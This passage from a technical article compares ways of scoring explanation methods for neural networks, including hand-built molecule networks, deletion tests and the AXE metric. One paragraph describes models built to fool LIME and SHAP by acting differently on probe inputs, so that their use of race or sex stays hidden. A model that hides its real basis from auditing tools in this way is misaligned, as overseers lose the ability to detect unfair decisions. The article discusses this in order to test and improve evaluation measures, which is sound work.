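The evidence mask marks every atom in every occurrence of the motif, including neighbours that only have to be present. It follows the network's rule even where that differs slightly from the original chemical pattern. For one motif, the two gave different verdicts or atoms in 184 of 248 molecules, so scoring against the original pattern would have penalised explanation methods for errors they didn't make.

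### Scores on the hand-built networks

The networks come in two versions with different readouts. Let *pᵢ* be the product of atom *i*'s final responses, which is positive only if the atom passes every check. The two readouts are:

Maximum readout = the largest *pᵢ* in the molecule

Capped readout = max(0, 1 − the product of max(0, 1 − *pᵢ*) over all atoms)

The capped readout is 1 if at least one atom has a *pᵢ* of 1 or more, and 0 if every *pᵢ* is 0. Both versions classified every test molecule correctly.

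Matuszek and colleagues computed AUROC and AP within each molecule and averaged them over molecules. The table gives the means over the 14 motifs. Saliency is the plain gradient, and "gradient × input" multiplies it by the input value. The path for integrated gradients runs from a blank molecule to the real one. SubgraphX searches for an important group of atoms, GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction, and PGExplainer trains a second network to score bonds.

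| Method | AUROC, maximum | AUROC, capped | AP, maximum | AP, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| SHAP, by sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.343 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.812 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.404 |
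| All scores equal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.343 | 0.343 |

Integrated gradients did best with the capped readout and ranked every molecule perfectly for 11 of the 14 motifs. SHAP did almost as well on average but produced far fewer perfect rankings. For the largest motif, it ranked only 3 of 22 molecules perfectly. SHAP estimates its scores from random samples, and taking more samples improved them.

On 13 of the motifs, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer returned blank explanations in which every atom had the same score, so both had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 and an AP equal to the evidence share. On the formyl group, both were perfect or nearly so. Their means look slightly better than random guessing, although neither method was guessing. On a molecule of 25 atoms with an evidence share of 0.343, random scores would have an average AP of 0.42, which is higher than either method's mean.

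Poor settings don't seem to be the main reason for the failures. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings for GNNExplainer on a single molecule with one of the simplest motifs, and none gave a correct explanation. PGExplainer has a more basic problem, because it scores a bond from the final responses of the two atoms it joins, and most atoms in these networks end with responses of zero. It therefore can't distinguish many bonds inside the motif from bonds outside it.

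### Same predictions, different explanations

Changing the readout left every prediction correct but lowered the AUROC of saliency from 0.972 to 0.500. When the motif is present, the output of the capped readout is at its ceiling, so a tiny change in any atom has no effect and the gradient is zero for all atoms. Integrated gradients avoid this because their path starts at a blank molecule, where the output is 0, and passes through the point where it rises to 1.

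With the maximum readout, if a molecule contains the motif twice, the gradient flows only to the occurrence with the largest value, and the other gets no importance. If the two occurrences are separate and equal in size, half of the evidence ranks first and the other half ties with the irrelevant atoms, so AUROC is 0.75. This helps explain why integrated gradients had an AUROC of only 0.870 on one small and very common motif with the maximum readout, but 1.000 with the capped readout.

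Matuszek and colleagues then rewrote the formyl network to make particular methods succeed or fail. In one version, they moved the check for the oxygen to an earlier round, and PGExplainer became perfect. In another, they added rounds of messages between neighbours that did not affect the prediction. Integrated gradients still had a mean AUROC of 0.97, but the share of molecules the method ranked perfectly fell from 100% to 7.6%.

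The remaining errors of integrated gradients show that "what the model used" can be unclear even when every weight is known. One motif contains a nitrogen atom, and its network has separate circuits for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours. If the fourth carbon is not part of the motif, deleting it leaves the prediction unchanged because the three-neighbour circuit takes over. But at partial strength, as on the path that integrated gradients follow, that carbon can determine whether the four-neighbour circuit responds. The method therefore gives it importance, and for this motif 173 of 1,137 molecules had an imperfect ranking.

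The benchmark counts this as an error because the network doesn't need the extra carbon. The network does process that carbon, however, so a reader tracing the calculation rather than the rule might want to see it. The mask in *WOMBAT* marks the atoms the rule requires, which is the more useful standard for most purposes.

### Molecules without evidence and scores for bonds

Some molecules consist entirely of the motif. AUROC is undefined for them, so Matuszek and colleagues leave them out.

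Molecules without the motif have no evidence to rank, but an explanation can still be misleading if it singles out an atom. The benchmark tests for this with a standard rule for outliers. Let *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ be the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the atoms' scores. The explanation passes if every score lies between:

*Q*₁ − 1.5 × (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) and *Q*₃ + 1.5 × (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

Every method tested passed on every molecule, except PGExplainer, which failed on one of 140,000. The test excluded SubgraphX because it always returns a group of atoms.

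This near-perfect result is weak evidence of quality, because a blank explanation passes automatically. The rule also fails to flag explanations that highlight a large part of a molecule. If four of eight atoms score 1 and the others 0, the limits are −1.5 and 2.5, and the explanation passes although it marks half of the molecule as important. An evaluator could also compare the highest scores on molecules with and without the motif, if the scores are on a common scale.

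PGExplainer scores bonds instead of atoms, so Matuszek and colleagues give each atom the sum of the scores of its bonds. This favours atoms with many bonds. Suppose that every bond in the motif scores 0.5 and every other bond scores 0.2. The motif bonds all rank above the others, but an atom outside the motif with three bonds gets 0.6, more than the 0.5 given to an atom at the end of the motif with a single bond. Taking each atom's highest bond score would avoid this error, because every atom in a connected motif has at least one motif bond and no other atom has any. The choice made no difference where PGExplainer returned only zeros, but it could matter for a method that gives useful scores.

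### How far hand-built networks resemble trained ones

Unlike most trained networks, the hand-built ones have responses that switch cleanly on and off, most atoms end at exactly zero, and an atom whose code is all zeros behaves as if it were absent. The last property suits integrated gradients particularly well, because the method's path starts from a molecule whose codes are all zero.

To see how much the design matters, Matuszek and colleagues built another network with GINEConv, a standard type of layer, to detect molecules that contain both a bonded fluorine atom and a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. The network made no errors on about a million molecules, but the explanations of its predictions were much worse. The last column gives the share of molecules without the full combination that passed the outlier test.

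| Method | Mean AUROC | Passed outlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.788 | 5.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.708 | 14.8% |
| Gradient × input | 0.708 | 22.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.708 | 15.2% |
| SubgraphX | 0.656 | – |
| SHAP, by sampling | 0.649 | 36.0% |
| PGExplainer | 0.500 | 100% |

Integrated gradients no longer scored higher than the other methods, and GNNExplainer matched them. One reason is that this network represents both oxygen and a blank atom by a row of zeros, so integrated gradients cannot distinguish an oxygen atom from a missing one. Saliency does give the oxygen some importance, but Matuszek and colleagues consider this accidental.

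The outlier test is also unreliable here. A molecule with fluorine but no carbon-oxygen double bond is negative, but the fluorine still raises the network's output. A faithful explanation should highlight the fluorine, and it fails the test as a result. PGExplainer passes every time because its explanations are blank.

Studies of trained networks also disagree about which method is best. When Agarwal and colleagues tested methods including integrated gradients on trained networks, SubgraphX gave the most accurate explanations on average, but the tests compared only the top quarter of the elements with the mask. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews several such comparisons and finds that the best method changes with the dataset and the network architecture.

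Matuszek and colleagues therefore warn against using their benchmark to declare one method better than another. A failure on a hand-built network proves that the method can fail even when the model follows the intended rule, and the readable weights help show why. It is unknown how often trained networks trigger the same failure.

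## What a ranking score leaves out and where other tests disagree

AUROC and average precision measure only whether the evidence ranks above everything else. They ignore how far apart the scores are, and they depend on the mask being correct. Other tests measure the size of the scores or the model's behaviour, and they often give a different result for the same explanation.

### Same order, different margins

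Suppose that two models give the bag of five handwritten sevens these attention weights, invented for illustration.

| Item | Mask | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.204 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.190 |

Both models rank the items 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, so both have an AUROC and an AP of 1. Anyone reading model A's weights would see that two items matter. Model B's weights are almost equal, and a heatmap would show the first four items in nearly the same shade. Rounding model B's weights to two decimal places would lower its AUROC to 0.67 and its AP to 0.50.

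*WOMBAT*, the benchmark of hand-built networks, warns that a perfect AUROC means some threshold separates the evidence from everything else, but the score doesn't show where that threshold lies. For model A, any threshold above 0.03 and up to 0.45 works. For model B, the threshold must be above 0.202 and no higher than 0.203. A user without a mask might try 0.2, the average weight in a bag of five. That selects the right two items for model A, but four items for model B.

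### Measures that use the size of the scores

Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of the total score that falls on the evidence:

RMA = sum of the scores of the evidence elements / sum of all scores

Model A has an RMA of 0.94 and model B has 0.41, barely above the 0.40 that equal weights would give. Zhou and colleagues measured the same quantity in beer reviews, as the share of attention on the articles.

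Unlike AUROC and average precision, RMA depends on the values of the scores as well as their order. Adding a constant to every score changes it, and negative scores can make it meaningless. LIME's signed scores for the film review add up to −0.14, and its scores for the three evidence tokens alone also add up to −0.14, so its RMA is a perfect 1.00. With absolute values the RMA is 0.73, and with negative scores set to zero it is 0.65. SHAP gets 0.71, so which method scores higher depends on how negative scores are treated.

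Relevance rank accuracy (RRA) takes as many top-scoring elements as the mask marks as evidence, and reports what share of the evidence is among them. SHAP and the gradient method tied on the film review under this rule. RRA is easy to interpret, but it ignores how far apart the scores are and uses a cut-off that a user can't apply without knowing how much evidence there is. A random ranking's average RRA equals the share of elements that are evidence.

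*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) reports both measures for explanations of a network that answers questions about images. Over all correct answers in one comparison, integrated gradients had a mean relevance rank accuracy (RRA) of 0.53 and guided Grad-CAM, another gradient-based method, had 0.52. When the comparison included only cases with more than 1,000 pixels, integrated gradients had 0.65 and guided Grad-CAM had the higher score, 0.68.

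In the pointing game, an explanation scores a hit if its highest-scoring element is evidence, and the result is the share of inputs with a hit. This suits a user who will look at only one spot. It doesn't distinguish the three methods on the film review, because each method's top token is evidence, whether LIME's scores are signed or absolute. On images, some evaluators also count a near miss as a hit, so they have to choose a tolerance.

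### Comparing whole distributions

A mask treats all evidence as equally important. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* replaces the mask with graded values, which it calls Synthetic Artificial Intelligence Ground Truth (SAIG). One of its tests uses silhouettes of artificial birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. A part's importance is how much the model's output falls when the researchers remove the part, and every pixel of the part gets that value. The design also calls for training images with missing parts, so that a bird without a tail resembles inputs the model was trained on.

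The framework compares an explanation *e* with the graded truth *g* in three ways. The first two treat both as distributions, so the values in each should add up to 1.

- Similarity adds up the smaller of *eᵢ* and *gᵢ* over all elements. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 if they don't overlap.
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence adds up *gᵢ* × log(*gᵢ* / (*eᵢ* + ε) + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better.
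- AUC-Borji is a version of AUROC that compares the evidence with randomly drawn elements.

Similarity and KL divergence both respond to the margins between scores, but they can disagree about which method is better. If the truth for the film review gives each evidence token one third, SHAP has a similarity of 0.67 and the gradient method 0.60. KL divergence favors the gradient method, because SHAP gave "nap" exactly zero and KL divergence heavily penalizes missing evidence. With natural logarithms, the gradient method's divergence is 0.54, while SHAP's depends on the arbitrary constant ε. It is about 5.0 if ε is one ten-millionth and 1.9 if ε is one thousandth.

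AUC-Borji needs yes-or-no labels, so the evaluator must decide which graded values count as evidence. If the random sample can include evidence, even a perfect ranking has an expected score below 1. That score is 1 minus half the share of elements that are evidence, or 0.8 when the share is 40%.

The measures disagreed on the bird silhouettes as well.

| Method | Similarity (higher is better) | AUC-Borji (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
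|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |
| SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |

Of the six methods tested, LIME scored worst on similarity but best on the other two measures. LIME and SHAP worked on image segments that separate the bird from the background, so they gave the background little importance, which raises the AUC-Borji score. They did less well at dividing the importance among the parts of the bird.

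The similarity averages also hide large variation between images. For integrated gradients, the mean is 0.38 and the standard deviation across images is 0.43, which is close to the largest possible for that mean. Agreement must therefore have been nearly complete on some images and almost absent on others.

### Deleting the elements that rank first

In a deletion test, which needs no mask, the evaluator removes the highest-scoring elements from the input, runs the model again and records how much the probability of the original prediction falls. It should fall sharply if the model relied on those elements.

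DeYoung and colleagues included two such tests in ERASER, their collection of annotated text datasets:

Comprehensiveness = probability for the full text − probability without the top-scoring tokens

Sufficiency = probability for the full text − probability for the top-scoring tokens alone

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Both tests require choosing how many tokens to remove or keep. DeYoung and colleagues combined the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, which range from about 8 to 387 tokens in an average film review.

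| Scores on Movie Reviews | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Comprehensiveness ranks the three methods in the opposite order from AUPRC. The disagreement is even greater on CoS-E, the dataset of common-sense questions. LIME's AUPRC there was worse than random, but its comprehensiveness was 0.223, compared with 0.080 for attention and 0.072 for random scores. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention may be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it matches what people marked but not what the model used.

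That interpretation is reasonable, but the deletion test gives LIME an advantage because LIME also computes its scores by removing words and observing the model. LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets.

Deletion also creates texts unlike anything in the training data. On BoolQ, the dataset of yes-or-no questions, LIME's sufficiency was −0.154, meaning the model was more confident when given only the selected fragments than when given the whole article. This may reflect how the model handles fragments more than the quality of LIME's scores.

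Image researchers often use a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of importance and plots the model's confidence as they disappear. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so higher is better. *SAIL* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both tests, along with RMA and RRA, on models that detect eye disease in retinal scans. One version of its model had the best RMA (81.6%) and the best deletion score (54.3%) of six. Another had the worst RMA (45.3%) and the worst deletion score (74.0%), but the best insertion score (75.1%).

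Different models can react differently to damaged images, so part of these gaps may come from the models rather than the explanations. The mask is also lenient because it covers all retinal tissue. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation confined to the retina doesn't necessarily mark the disease.

### Opposite verdicts for two classes

The disagreement in ERASER might come from the annotators, since human marks are an imperfect ground truth. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* removes that possibility by inserting known evidence into the data. Its eight datasets use four features (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave and a trend), each either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. The study trained ResNet and InceptionTime networks and tested gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blanks out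 parts of the series and measures the effect.

For the deletion test, the study removed time steps one at a time in two orders and compared the results:

Degradation score = average of (probability after removing the lowest-scoring steps − probability after removing the same number of highest-scoring steps)

The test replaced a number of steps equal to the planted feature's length with either zeros or random noise. A higher degradation score is better.

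Explanations scored better for class 1 than for class 0 in seven of the eight datasets when measured against the planted evidence, but they scored better for class 0 in six when measured by deletion. For single series, the rank correlation between the two scores averaged between −0.18 and 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. A deletion score was therefore a very poor guide to whether an explanation had found the planted feature.

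The study suggests a cause only for level shifts, where the two tests agreed. The methods probably highlighted the moments when the level changed and not the whole shifted stretch, which lowers both scores. The study doesn't establish why the verdicts reversed elsewhere, but the table shows detailed results that offer a clue, from occlusion on the sine waves of different strength with noise replacing the deleted steps.

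| Network | Planted evidence: class 0 | Planted evidence: class 1 | Deletion: class 0 | Deletion: class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| InceptionTime | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The two tests disagree about which class has better explanations for ResNet, but not for InceptionTime. Both networks use the same data, so the reversal must depend partly on the network. One possible reason is that a series without its feature belongs to neither class, but the network must still assign it to one. If ResNet assigns such series to class 1, deleting the feature from a class 1 series can't lower the prediction much, however good the explanation is. ResNet's deletion scores for class 1 were mostly close to zero or negative across the study, which fits this account. An easy check would be to record each network's predictions on pure noise.

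The deletion score also depends on the replacement values. For integrated gradients on InceptionTime, with trends of different strength, the class 1 deletion score was 0.33 with noise and 0.72 with zeros, even though the explanations were identical.

### One ideal explanation for many models

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to comparing explanations with any fixed ideal. They propose three principles for grading an explanation:

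- Local contextualisation: the best explanation should be able to change with the input.
- Model relativism: it should be able to change with the model.
- On-manifold evaluation: the grade should depend only on how the model treats realistic inputs, and not on its response to artificial ones.

A mask drawn once for each input violates model relativism because it gives every model the same target. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) develops this point for Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions in different ways. One reason to explain such models is to find out how they differ, for example whether one of them uses race. When the target is the same for every model, an explanation method scores higher by hiding these differences.

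Their main example is a linear model with two features, whose coefficients serve as the ideal explanation. Under a rank comparison, an explanation that ranks the first feature above the second gets the same score whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. Yet the first model barely uses its second feature, while the other uses both about equally. AUROC and AP can't capture this difference either, because a mask that marks both features is identical for the two models.

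Rawal and colleagues also criticise the use of the same coefficients for every input, but this criticism is less convincing. A linear model applies the same rule to every input, so an explanation of that rule should stay the same. The explanation needs to change only if it is meant to show how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

Deletion tests and similar tests violate the third principle because they run the model on artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues show that the design of such a test can determine which method wins. Many of these tests measure how well the importance scores predict the model's output on altered copies of the input, so the method that does best is the one that fits its scores to those same copies. That method is LIME, SHAP or the plain gradient, depending on how the evaluator alters the inputs and measures the error.

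### AXE, a test without a mask or deletion

Rawal and colleagues propose to measure whether the features an explanation ranks first can predict the model's output on real data. Their method, AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), has four steps:

1. Take the *n* features with the largest absolute scores for an input.
2. Find the *k* inputs in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
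3. Predict the model's output for the original input from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every input and report how often the prediction is correct.

The evaluator should leave the original input out of the search in step 2, although the published algorithm doesn't specify this. An input's closest match is usually itself, so with *k* = 1 almost every explanation would otherwise get a perfect score.

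For one patient whom a network classified as diabetic, the AXE scores were 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for integrated gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient, with *n* = 4 and *k* = 5 neighbours. Each step of 0.2 is a single neighbour, so one case is weak evidence. *n* is also a cut-off like those in the first section. Rawal and colleagues suggest computing AXE for every *n* and taking the area under the curve.

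Their most demanding test uses models built to fool LIME or SHAP. The models base their decisions on race or sex but behave differently on the artificial inputs these methods generate, so the methods point to a harmless feature instead. The test covers ten combinations of model and dataset, from lending and criminal justice. A good measure should rate explanations that cite race or sex above those that cite the harmless feature.

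AXE succeeded in all ten cases. A measure based on altering the top feature succeeded in seven, and one based on altering the least important feature succeeded in three. On one lending model, the top-feature measure scored the honest explanations 0.032 and the decoy 0.148, while AXE scored them 1.00 and 0.68.

AXE can also reward a wrong explanation, because a feature can predict the model's output without the model using it. Suppose a lender's model decides by race alone, and postcode matches race perfectly in the data. An explanation that names postcode gets a perfect AXE score, although the model never uses postcode. No test limited to real inputs can distinguish this explanation from one that names race. The decoys didn't test this weakness, because they predicted the models' decisions much less well than race or sex did. Their AXE scores were between 0.68 and 0.77.

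Features that work only in combination are another problem. If a model gives a positive prediction when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four settings are equally common, either switch alone predicts the output no better than chance. AXE therefore gives a correct explanation 0.5 with *n* = 1, the same score it gives an irrelevant feature, but 1 with *n* = 2.

Rawal and colleagues restrict AXE to tabular data, where a column means the same thing in every row. The fourth word of one review doesn't correspond to the fourth word of another, so AXE doesn't directly apply to most of the texts and images in which people have marked the evidence.

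### What a known rule can answer

The objection about Rashomon sets applies fully to masks drawn by people, but not to a mask derived from the model's own rule. If Matuszek and colleagues changed which atoms one of their hand-built networks requires, the mask would change too.

Ranking and deletion tests also agree for these networks. *WOMBAT* proves that if an explanation has an AUROC of 1 on a network with the capped readout, some threshold gives perfect results on both kinds of deletion test. Removing the selected atoms lowers the output from 1 to 0, and keeping only those atoms leaves it at 1. The proof works because the mask contains every atom the rule requires and an atom with blank features behaves as if it were absent.

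The reverse doesn't hold. If a molecule contains two copies of the motif, an explanation can pass both tests by selecting all of one copy and one essential atom of the other. With five atoms in each copy, this explanation includes six of the ten evidence atoms. If all other atoms score zero, its AUROC is only 0.80.

Knowing the rule answers only part of the objection. A yes-or-no mask shows which elements the model uses but not how much each one matters, so the linear models with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.98 would still have the same mask.

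It can also be unclear when two models count as different. Matuszek and colleagues added redundant messages to their formyl network, which changed the explanations from integrated gradients but not the predictions. Model relativism allows the explanation to change if the extra messages count as a different mechanism, but the explanation should stay the same if they count as an idle part of the same mechanism. Scoring against the mask assumes the second view.

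Trained networks don't come with a written rule, so SAIG derives its truth from the trained model by intervening on the input. This truth covers both the model and the relative importance of its features, but it depends on the intervention. In SAIG's test on tables, each feature has 101 possible values between 0 and 1, and its importance is the change in output when the researchers lower it by one level. Measuring the effect of such a small change is nearly the same as computing a gradient. As expected, plain gradients came first, with a similarity of 0.98, while integrated gradients got 0.64 and LIME 0.56. Setting each feature to zero instead would have defined a different truth and might have changed which method came first.
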